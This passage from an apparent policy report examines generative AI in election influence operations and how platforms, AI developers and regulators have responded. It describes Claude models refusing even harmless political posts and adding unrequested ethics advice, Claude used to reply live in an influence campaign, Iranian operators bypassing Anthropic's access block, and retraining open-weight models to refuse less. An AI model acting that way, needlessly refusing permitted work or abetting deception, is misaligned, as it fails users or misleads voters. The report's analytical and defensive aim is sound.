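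The conference that Bode and Groome summarise presented research on what people asked, how accurate the answers were and what worried election officials. It took place days before the vote, so the research could not cover the result.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* that fears about generative AI and elections are greater than the evidence supports. Their argument depends on three premises.

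**Demand limits misinformation.** Most people do not look for false political stories, and those who do can already find more than they have time to read. Additional stories then compete for the same small audience. The Internet Research Agency's audience was concentrated, which fits this argument. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same argument, but say it may apply best to polarised, close races in which the main parties are about equally good at reaching voters.

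The premise is weakest where software selects what people see. The French AI-generated sites reached 15.7 million people in a month, largely through Google, and many of those visitors were presumably not looking for false stories about pension rules. But those stories drew people with an ordinary interest in money, and a partisan smear may appeal less to people outside the party.

**Quality was already sufficient.** A false caption on an old clip, or even footage from a video game, can deceive people who are inclined to believe it, so more realism adds little. The prevalence of cheap fakes supports this, at least for posts that people view for only a few seconds. The argument does not apply to conversations, where a fake has to keep responding, or to operators who cannot write the audience's language. Kapoor and Narayanan exclude scams from their argument because a more sophisticated video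 might well persuade more victims.

**Personalisation adds little.** In the large British chatbot experiment, personal details added less than half a point to an effect of more than eight points. A campaign outside the laboratory must also obtain the details and deliver each message to the right person. But the experiment's participants knew they were talking with a machine. The MEK-linked operator used personal information to imitate somebody the targets already knew, which the experiments on tailored arguments did not test.

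Simon and Altay add that alarm can itself draw attention away from other harms of AI, encourage poor policy, and reduce people's trust in democracy and satisfaction with it. All three premises concern how well individual messages spread and persuade, so even if they are right, many accounts acting together could have an effect that none would have alone.

### Whether AI swarms can fake a consensus

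Schroeder and colleagues warn of malicious AI swarms, which they define as AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in varied wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could enter several communities at once and make a minority opinion look like the majority view in each. Because people adjust their views to what others around them seem to think, the swarm could persuade them without any outstanding argument.

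It would also make widespread agreement a less reliable guide to whether a claim is true. Suppose that 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if they decide independently, but only 60% of the time if they all copy one source. One operator can control what 101 similar comments say, and a reader who assumes that they are independent will be far too confident.

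This argument can work even if each comment is mediocre, but it still depends on people seeing the comments. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional and more likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. Investigators have observed some of what the argument describes.

| Part of the argument | Evidence from real operations |
|---|---|
| Lasting identity and memory | The MEK-linked operators used a shared agent platform that kept memory files from one session to the next |
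| Coordination in varied words | The same operators ran Instagram accounts on a common schedule and adapted the posts to different audiences |
| Adaptation to reactions | Claude replied to the activist's contacts in live conversations; no case includes proof of a network that improves itself from engagement data |
| Little supervision | American officials described agents that opened accounts and posted by themselves in 2026, but considered the campaigns crude |
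| Several platforms | Common, and possible without AI |
| A fake consensus that changes real opinions | Not measured in any of these cases |

The nearest thing to a complete swarm is a design by GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained its internal documents, which describe AI personas that draw on people's social media profiles and adapt in real time. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company "seems to be" using AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) goes further, reporting a dossier on 117 members of the US Congress and asserting that the accounts "listened, learned, and persuaded". Internal documents can show what a company planned or built, but not that anyone was persuaded. As of November 2025, Graphika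 had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign.

Schroeder and colleagues also treat the Pravda network as proof that operators already plant material for chatbots to absorb. The Manchester and Bern researchers dispute that interpretation.

### Trust in genuine material

A deepfake can do harm even if nobody believes it. The law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), thinks the main danger is that dishonest people will dismiss real footage as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor says a viewer who knows an ad is synthetic may still feel worse about the person in it. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they seemed quite effective at stirring partisan animosity in 2024.

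These are informed opinions rather than measurements. The video experiment offers some indirect support, because its 87 viewers labelled 36% of genuine clips as AI-generated. A politician who calls a real recording fake would therefore find many people ready to agree. Ordinary audiences may be less suspicious, because nobody has told them to expect fakes.

Too much suspicion can make people's judgements less accurate overall. Suppose that 95% of the videos people see are genuine, and that they accept 90% of the genuine ones and 60% of the fakes. They judge 87.5% of all videos correctly. If warnings then make them more sceptical, so that they accept only 60% of the genuine videos and 30% of the fakes, they catch more fakes, but their overall accuracy falls to 60.5%. A survey that measured only how often people reject fakes would show an improvement.

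Chatbots are not yet a reliable way to settle such doubts. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested them between February and August 2026. Ahmed reports that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including material they had made themselves. They did consistently reject election conspiracy theories.

A fall in trust is also hard to attribute to synthetic media because, as Schroeder and colleagues note, trust in the media, science and government was already declining. Simon and Altay suggest that news coverage of deepfakes might add to the decline, even among people who have never seen one. Scepticism can also help if it leads people to outlets that check their facts. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, record what they saw, and test whether they still accept genuine material.

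### Effects that present studies would miss

Most studies are too small to detect effects that could decide a close election. In a race near 50–50, a study needs about 4/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* in how they vote, at the usual 5% significance level. That is 10,000 people per group for a difference of two percentage points, and a million for 0.2 points. A smaller study that finds no effect therefore can't rule out a shift large enough to change a very close result.

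How much a campaign's small effects add up depends on how long each one lasts. If a campaign moves opinion by *e* points every month, and a fraction *r* of any earlier change survives each month, the total approaches *e*/(1 − *r*). With a monthly effect of 0.1 points and a survival rate of 40%, roughly the rate measured for GPT-4o in the British experiment, the total never exceeds 0.17 points. If 95% survived, perhaps because friends kept repeating the message, the total would approach two points. A study lasting a few weeks would measure almost the same effect in both cases.

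Local effects are hard to see in national averages. A false story that changes 500 votes in a district of 50,000 voters would shift the result there by one percentage point, but those votes would be only 0.0005% of a national electorate of 100 million.

Better designs are possible, although most need data that platforms hold. After a platform removes a fake network, researchers could compare people who saw its posts with similar people who would have seen them a day later. For Radio Lengo Songo, they could compare villages just inside the range of its signal with villages just outside it. Researchers studying AI swarms should ask people what they think their neighbours believe, because a fake consensus would probably change people's impressions of what others believe before it changed their own opinions.

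## What platforms and AI developers have tried, and how it performed

Several companies handle a deceptive post before anyone reads it, and each has a chance to stop it. An AI developer can refuse the request to write it or close the customer's account. A platform can label the post, recommend it to fewer people, stop paying the account's owner or remove the account. The companies mostly publish counts of their own actions, such as accounts closed or ads removed. These counts can rise because enforcement has improved or because abuse has increased, so outside tests are more useful where they exist.

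### Refusals and bans by AI developers

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many run separate software that screens what customers ask for and what the model writes. Meta says it also filters content from known influence operations out of its training data. After closing an account for misuse, a developer can look for other accounts that behave the same way.

Anthropic identified several of the operations in its report through its own monitoring, but it found the one at Radio Lengo Songo after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but people working for three Iranian propaganda bodies got around the block by using foreign phone numbers and hiding their location. Anthropic identified them partly because they later named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude.

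*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily 17 models from eight developers would write posts for state propaganda campaigns. The researchers' monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Software extracts the claims, estimates how much harm each would do if it were false and widely believed, and checks whether it is true. The researchers sample 50 high-harm claims a week and exclude from the scores any that the check found true.

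They asked each model for a post promoting each claim, using four different prompts. The simplest requested a social media post, while the most elaborate told the model to act as a news influencer or campaigner. None mentioned propaganda or the origin of the claim. Another model judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human ratings 92% of the time. A tested model passed if it refused, left the claim out or removed most of the harm, and failed if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it more harmful. The integrity score is the percentage of passes.

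| Model | Integrity score | Made the claim more harmful | Complied with harmless political requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87% | Under 1% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 75% | 1% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 0% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38% | 17% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 34% | 16% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 22% | 10% | 97% |
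| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 9% | 62% | 96% |

The developer mattered more than model size. All three Mistral models failed at least 87% of the time and often invented details. One added an accusation about turning deadly pathogens into weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but toned down the claim in 35% of its responses. A direct request succeeded more often than the other prompts, so an operator may not need an elaborate cover story.

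The last column comes from a control test with 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. The Claude models' high integrity scores partly reflect general caution about political posts, which also inconveniences honest users. Haiku, for example, added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as toning down the claim.

Another control used accurate claims critical of China. Kimi K3 complied with only 24% of the requests involving these claims, and its provider blocked some requests before they reached the model. Quelle and colleagues argue that this censorship inflates Kimi's integrity score. That is uncertain, because the claims in the main test came from state-backed Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, which presumably rarely criticise China.

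The benchmark has other limits. Every prompt was in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages. The July 2026 test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark measures whether a model will write a post, not whether the post would persuade anyone, and it does not cover the ordinary programming that made up much of the work on BBS's platform.

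Even a 91% refusal rate adds little to the cost of automated posting. If each request costs a hundredth of a cent and one in eleven succeeds, a usable post costs about a tenth of a cent. Repeated refusals are a bigger problem for the operator if they lead the developer to investigate and close the account.

An operator can avoid that risk by downloading a model. Gemma 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Ministral 14B are open-weight, so anyone can retrain them to refuse less often, and the developer cannot add a filter to downloaded copies or take them back. Strict developers can keep propagandists off their own services, but across the market, refusals hinder them only on tasks that downloadable models cannot do well enough.

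### Finding networks by their behaviour

Platforms can look for signs that one operator controls many accounts, such as accounts that share a device or internet address, or that post the same link within seconds of each other. AI can vary the wording of posts, but a person or program still has to create and run the accounts.

In one of Meta's August 2026 cases, a Russian network prepared Facebook Pages months before Hungary's election and had some of them post legitimate news. It then renamed them all at the same time just before its campaign. Another network, run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, used language models to write unique articles for its websites, but some of its accounts posted identical messages in quick succession.

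Meta concluded in that report that behavioural detection still works against influence operations that use AI. All the networks it described had used generative AI, and Meta had found them through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. These cases show that using AI does not make a network undetectable. But Meta was assessing itself, and the report could not include networks that had escaped detection, so it does not show what share of such networks Meta catches.

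Judging by follower counts, detection sometimes seems to come late. The Burke Institute had hardly any followers when Meta removed it, but an Iranian network aimed mainly at Azerbaijan had 77,200 on Instagram, and the Israel-based network had about three times as many. Some of these followers may have been fake, but the two larger networks had clearly had time to grow.

Outside evidence is mostly indirect. Most of the accounts IntelEye bought did not work, which could reflect effective enforcement or a dishonest seller. But Two Six Technologies kept finding thousands of fake or automated accounts on X, and the University of Zurich's accounts lasted for months on Reddit. None of these cases tests Meta's system. Researchers could test it by creating a known number of harmless fake accounts and counting how many Meta removed, but they would need Meta's permission to avoid breaking its rules.

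Removal also does not end a campaign whose sponsor still has money. Meta says that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". The company has removed 53 networks from Russia since it began publishing such cases, and Doppelganger's operators responded to years of enforcement by starting several smaller campaigns. An operator still loses accounts and followers with each removal.

### Recommendations and payments

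Platforms can also cut off the readers and income that content farms and slop accounts need. Google's Discover feed recommended hundreds of AI-generated sites in France. Google says it keeps most mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover, and that may still be true, because a small fraction of a huge supply can fill much of a feed.

Google Search has also stopped warning users when a search returns few reputable results, which is the situation that people who exploit data voids look for. Indicator reports that researchers discovered the change by accident in February 2025.

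YouTube acts against mass-produced videos under a rule on "inauthentic content". In January 2026, it closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion lifetime views, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. In July, it clarified which videos cannot earn money. LinkedIn now recommends AI slop less often, and Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August.

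The channels had drawn 4.7 billion views before YouTube acted, which would have earned them $4.7 million at an illustrative $1 per thousand views. Closing them may not have reduced how much of this material viewers see, since owners can open new channels. YouTube also missed some channels until journalists found them. After Indicator reported in February 2026 on AI-generated videos of fake court cases, YouTube banned six channels and stopped payments to four others.

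According to Compare the Cloud, the platforms' common test is whether a real person had a hand in the content. That suits a policy against slop but is a poor test for deception, because it would reject a harmless cartoon made entirely by software and could allow a forged news report that a person had edited.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined the European Union's public database of moderation decisions in *Drowning in AI Slop*. About 9% of Instagram's entries between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and in nearly all of these cases Instagram removed the content or reduced its visibility. The entries provide little information about the content that Instagram missed.

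Meta has also paid people who spread falsehoods. It accepted a well-known hoax publisher into its expanded payment programme for creators, according to Indicator. Meta has stopped reducing the reach of false claims in the United States, and America's Last Line of Defense, a network of hoax pages, says it is growing faster than ever.

The best before-and-after figures on advertising concern "nudify" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people. Indicator found more than 12,000 ads for them on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2025. Meta then announced that it would sue the companies responsible and improve its detection, but Indicator found 13,000 more ads in the following months. These counts depend on how Indicator searched, but they show no decline. Meta says it removed over 344,000 such ads between November 2025 and January 2026, far more than Indicator found. Either Indicator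 had seen only a small share of the ads, or enforcement, the number of ads or both had increased sharply.

The advertisers exploited loopholes in Meta's transparency tools to hide their identities. Checking who pays for an ad could make this harder, but would also reduce Meta's revenue from scam ads.

### Where provenance data and watermarks disappear

Platforms can label an AI-generated picture automatically if the file contains a signal they recognise. The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records are known as Content Credentials. The process has four steps:

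1. The AI tool adds a record of how it made the file and signs it cryptographically, so that later changes to the record are detectable.
2. Someone uploads the file, and the platform checks the signature against a list of trusted certificates.
3. The platform decides whether to show users a label.
4. If someone downloads the file and posts it elsewhere, the next platform needs the record to repeat the check.

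The record can fail to reach viewers at any step. Some tools never add one. In March 2026, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to put Content Credentials on images and videos from its own AI website, although the company sits on the coalition's steering committee. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and platforms may lose it when they convert uploads to another format, as *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out. Some platforms read the record but do not display it.

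In a Washington Post test reproduced by the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the Content Credentials on an AI-generated video. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, in a description they had to click to see.

A watermark is harder to lose because it consists of slight, invisible changes to the picture's pixels. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files from the platforms, most of the original signals had gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise files from those companies. However, a platform needs access to the right detector for each watermark. A missing watermark also does not prove that a picture is genuine, because some tools do not add one.

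AI companies' public detectors have been unreliable. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 providers of AI tools. Seven providers appeared to have none, and only one of the other six had a detector that identified all the test images made with the provider's own tool.

### How often platforms label AI content

Indicator has audited labelling twice by posting AI-generated images and videos and checking which ones received a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test with files from ten AI tools.

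| Test | What the testers posted | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall; Pinterest was best at labelling images, with 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, making 59 posts on four platforms | 61% overall; Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

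Labelling seems to be improving, but the tests are not closely comparable. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% partly depends on which tools made the files, because platforms recognise some signals better than others. In March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The March audit used only Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and the September test had just 17 files.

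The tests were also easy, because in September 15 of the 17 files contained a signal that free verification tools could read, and the researchers had not tried to remove it. Someone trying to deceive people would have good reason to remove it, so the results are closer to a best case than to what happens with hostile users.

Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also checked 400 posts by real users by hand, which they found by searching Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for subjects such as floods, war and Trump. They identified 43 deepfakes, using a broad legal definition that includes realistic depictions of invented events. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 48%. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. The median deepfake in their wider sample,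 which included posts found by searching for AI-related terms, had 160,000 views.

Some labels are easy to miss, since only 60% of labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were visible without opening the description. The share of YouTube posts with a label rose sharply among those uploaded in the third quarter of 2026, after the company introduced its own detection system in May. The new system may have caused the rise, but people may also have uploaded more AI videos.

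Earlier figures for real posts were also low. AI Forensics, a European research group, found in 2025 that about half of the AI imagery in TikTok's top search results had labels, compared with 23% on Instagram. The Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts.

Stricter detection would also wrongly label more human work. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found appeal procedures for mislabelled human work only at Pinterest and Vimeo. It also found that few platforms do more than add a label when users break the disclosure rules, so users who hide their use of AI often risk no further penalty.

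### What labels do to belief and sharing

Labels make people somewhat less likely to believe misleading AI-generated images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing such images. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. The AI label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post, perhaps because people share striking pictures for entertainment whether or not they believe them.

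Readers may treat an AI label as a warning, even though it does not indicate whether a claim is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made people less willing to believe or share headlines, even when the headlines were true or written by people. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

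Labels may also do little against persuasive arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. Labels seem better suited to forged pictures than to political chatbots, because a photograph is useful as evidence only if the event happened, whereas readers can judge the reasoning in a policy argument without knowing who wrote it.

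#### Whether unlabelled fakes gain credibility

When a platform labels only some fakes, people may trust the rest more. Researchers first found this "implied truth effect" with fact-check warnings. It persists even when participants are told how the labelling works, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found a similar side effect of AI labels. They showed 1,354 people true and false claims, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but participants became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. They also became more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images. A propagandist who puts a false caption on a real photograph could therefore benefit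 from a policy meant to stop deepfakes. Other studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that labelling can also make unlabelled AI fakes more believable.

Whether labelling reduces belief in fakes overall depends on how many of them receive a label. Suppose that a platform labels a share *c* of fakes, that a label lowers belief by *d*, and that each unlabelled fake gains *u*. If all fakes have equal audiences, labelling lowers average belief only when

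*c·d* > (1 − *c*)·*u*.

Labelling backfires if unlabelled fakes gain more than about 0.07 standard deviations, assuming the 33% coverage found among real posts and an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. At 61% coverage, the threshold rises to about 0.22. None of these experiments measured this gain (*u*) on a real platform, but the calculation shows why partial labelling is risky and better coverage matters.

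Few people seem to look beyond the label. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, users saw more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook during 29 days in October 2024. Users acted on the label, presumably by tapping it, on nearly 6 million items across all of Meta's apps, which is at most 1.7% of the labelled items they saw. The label's wording therefore matters more than any explanation behind it.

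### From professional fact-checkers to Community Notes

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States, calling fact-checkers "too politically biased". The fact-check labels stopped appearing there in April. In June, Google stopped supporting ClaimReview, the code that helped its products display fact-checks, and in October it ended a partnership to develop AI tools with the British fact-checker Full Fact.

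Meta's old fact-checking program had also missed most of the false posts in one test. Dimitriadis, Maitland and Sadeghi (2025), in *Before Shutdown, Meta's Fact-Checking Program Only Labeled 14 Percent*, searched Meta's platforms for posts that spread 30 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. Only 14% of the posts they found were labeled as false. Even after a fact-checker debunks a claim, the platform still has to find each new version of it.

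Meta's replacement, Community Notes, copies a system on X. Users write short corrections, and other users rate them. Meta's *Community Notes* explains that the company does not decide which posts need a note. The software publishes a note when enough people who have usually disagreed rate it as helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but an accurate correction can fail because the two sides disagree about the subject.

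Most proposed community notes are never published. In the six months to September 2025, people wrote 15,000 notes on Meta's platforms, and Meta published 900 of them, or 6%, according to Full Fact (2025). X published about 28,000 of the 325,000 notes proposed there in the same period, or 8.7%. Indicator cautions that X's programme also started small, with about 9,000 notes in its first six months.

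A year later, Indicator checked Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% for X's programme. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking programme had labelled. Indicator's finding and Meta's claim can both be true, because volunteers choose different posts from professionals. But the additional notes do not make up for the missing ones if volunteers mainly correct less harmful claims.

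Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, worries that polarising claims are the most likely to go without a note. The publication rule gives some reason to expect this, because people with opposing politics may readily agree that a picture of a shark in a flooded street is fake, but not that an allegation of election fraud is false. Notes can therefore help expose AI-generated images even if they work badly for political claims. In a study of five years of X posts with notes, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, 11% of the notes referred to AI-generated content, while only 1% of the posts had mentioned AI.

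## What regulators have required, and what enforcement has achieved

Platforms and AI developers take most of their measures against deceptive content voluntarily and can drop them, as Meta did with its American fact-checkers. Laws can make such measures compulsory and punish the businesses behind the deception. The main laws cover disclosure of AI use, deceptive trade practices, harmful or political deepfakes, and the duties of platforms.

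| Rule | Applies to | Main duty | Penalty | Date and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Mark AI output; label deepfakes and some text | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| US rule on fake reviews | Businesses that create, sell or buy reviews | No invented reviewers or paid-for praise | Up to $53,088 per violation | In force since 21 October 2024 |
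| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duties | Platforms that host users' posts | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | Up to $53,088 per violation | In force since 19 May 2026 |
| California's AB 2839 | People who share deceptive election content | Do not share it; label parody | None while blocked | Signed September 2024; blocked permanently in August 2025 |
| California's AB 2655 | Online platforms | Act against deceptive election content | None while blocked | Blocked in August 2025; the state appealed |
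| EU Digital Services Act | Large platforms | Assess risks each year; give researchers data | Fines | In force for large platforms since 2023 |

### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act divides disclosure duties between the company that supplies an AI system and whoever uses it to publish. The supplier must mark the output in machine-readable form, such as with watermarks or provenance data, and must ensure that a chatbot's users know they are not talking with a person. The publisher must add labels that people can see.

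The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) explains that deepfakes need a visible label. The definition of a deepfake is broad and covers images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events. Text needs a label only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest and no person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control. Praise for a food supplement is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest, so a seller who has a chatbot invent 50 happy customers probably doesn't have to label the text.

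National authorities enforce most of these rules and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, though they must take a smaller firm's size into account. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems directly. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test their models and order changes, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

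The EU amended the Act shortly before these duties began. The amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027. It did not change the substance of the transparency duties, as the law firm Goodwin stresses in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Suppliers of systems already on the market did get extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add the machine-readable marks, according to Usercentrics, which sells privacy-compliance software. Nobody has to go back and label material published before the August date, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

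A code of practice sets out practical steps for complying. Independent experts wrote it (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*), and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The signatures show interest among companies that want to comply, but a content farm that conceals its use of AI has no reason to sign.

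Europe is not alone in requiring labels. China's labelling rules date from September 2025, and India and South Korea have rules of their own.

It is unclear how much labels help, even when publishers comply. EU DisinfoLab summarises a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. The review recommends labelling AI text but found that results were inconsistent and depended on the label's design.

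### Fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates fake reviews whether or not AI wrote them. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) prohibits businesses from buying or selling fake reviews or fake indicators of social media influence, paying for praise or criticism, and presenting review sites they control as independent. The rule covers reviews attributed to people who do not exist, and NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) gives AI-generated reviews as an example. The same prohibition seems to cover a synthetic influencer who recommends a supplement, since the influencer cannot have taken it.

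The rule applies to deception however it is produced, so the FTC does not have to prove that a language model wrote the text, which is difficult when the text is only two or three sentences long.

Enforcement began in December 2025, when FTC staff sent warning letters to ten companies that might have broken the rule, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. In April 2026, the agency brought a case against TruHeight, a Nevada company selling supplements marketed as making children taller. The FTC alleged that employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and that automated profiles posing as real people posted software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The agency did not specify what software wrote the comments.

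TruHeight and its two owners settled. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but they will pay only $750,000 because, according to the FTC, they cannot afford the rest. The $750,000 equals the maximum penalty for about 14 violations. If each of 1,000 fake reviews counted as one violation, the maximum would be $53 million. For a small firm, the practical limit on a penalty is what it can pay. The settlement also covers unsupported health claims, so it does not show how much of the penalty was for the reviews.

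In May 2026 the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general filed a complaint against Premium Home Service, a supposed home-repair business that allegedly employed no technicians. It used fake local listings and bought some of its reviews, and its owner's relatives wrote others, according to Inside Privacy's account of the complaint in *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. Inside Privacy sees the two cases as a sign that enforcement is increasing. Neither case depends on generative AI, and employees and relatives wrote many of the reviews.

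### Rytr and the liability of toolmakers

The harder legal issue is whether a company breaks the law by selling software that writes the reviews. Rytr, a small American firm, sells a writing assistant with 43 functions for writing emails, blogs, story plots and other text. One of them drafted customer reviews.

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the complaint, a user supplied a little information and Rytr's software returned a review full of specific details unrelated to that input. The FTC argued that these details would almost certainly be false for anyone who copied and posted them. It charged Rytr with giving subscribers the means to deceive, and with unfairly offering a service likely to fill the market with fake reviews. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands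 of them.

Rytr settled without a trial. In December 2024, the commissioners voted three to two for an order banning the company from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

One of the two dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman. On 22 December 2025 the FTC announced that it had voted 2–0 to set the order aside. It publicised the ten warning letters the same day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). The two decisions mean that the agency intends to pursue businesses that use fake reviews, but generally not those that sell writing software.

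The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal reasons and political ones. Under earlier decisions, a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception in three situations:

- It wrote the deceptive marketing material itself.
- Its product is deceptive by nature and has no legitimate use.
- It knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to deceive.

The new majority found that the complaint described none of these. Rytr's customers decided what to publish, an honest customer could edit the draft, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any published fake review. The majority also found that the unfairness charge failed because the complaint had not shown that consumers suffered or were likely to suffer substantial injury. The political reason was the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review past orders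 and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

Lack of evidence was a weakness in the 2024 case. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted at the time, in *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024), that the complaint did not allege that anyone had been deceived or that any review had been published. Investigators could have compared the generated text with reviews on shopping sites, but they did not, so the majority was guessing about what subscribers did.

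The guess was not unreasonable, though. Few honest customers need a thousand reviews, and Rytr could see from its own records which subscribers had produced them, which might amount to a "reason to know". Ferguson objected in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, printers and billboards, but the comparison is imperfect because none of those products adds invented details about something the user has never tried.

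The original ban probably had little practical effect. A general chatbot can write a thousand short reviews for a few cents, so users who lost the function in one product would have gone elsewhere. The reversal matters more as a signal to other toolmakers. The commissioners who set the order aside still accept that a supplier who knows about the deception can be liable. That would put a firm like Doublespeed, whose product includes fake people promoting goods, in a weaker position than Rytr.

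The FTC is also considering platforms' part in fraud. On 24 September 2026 it asked for public comment on whether to change its rule against impersonating businesses and government, or take other action against tools that optimise scam advertising. The request imposes no obligations on companies. The FTC said such tools let technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", according to Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*. That describes the incentive behind Meta's scam-advertising revenue quite well.

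### Intimate deepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images, real or AI-generated, that are shared without the subject's consent. It makes publishing them a crime and places separate duties on platforms. A platform must offer a clearly explained way to request removal, and must take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC (2026)). These duties apply to websites and apps that mainly host users' posts, according to the compliance guide *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

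The FTC chairman reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline. The day after it passed, Newsroom America reported that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the agency was still inviting people to report platforms that had ignored their removal requests, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Letters and complaint forms are early steps, and they don't show how many requests platforms meet on time.

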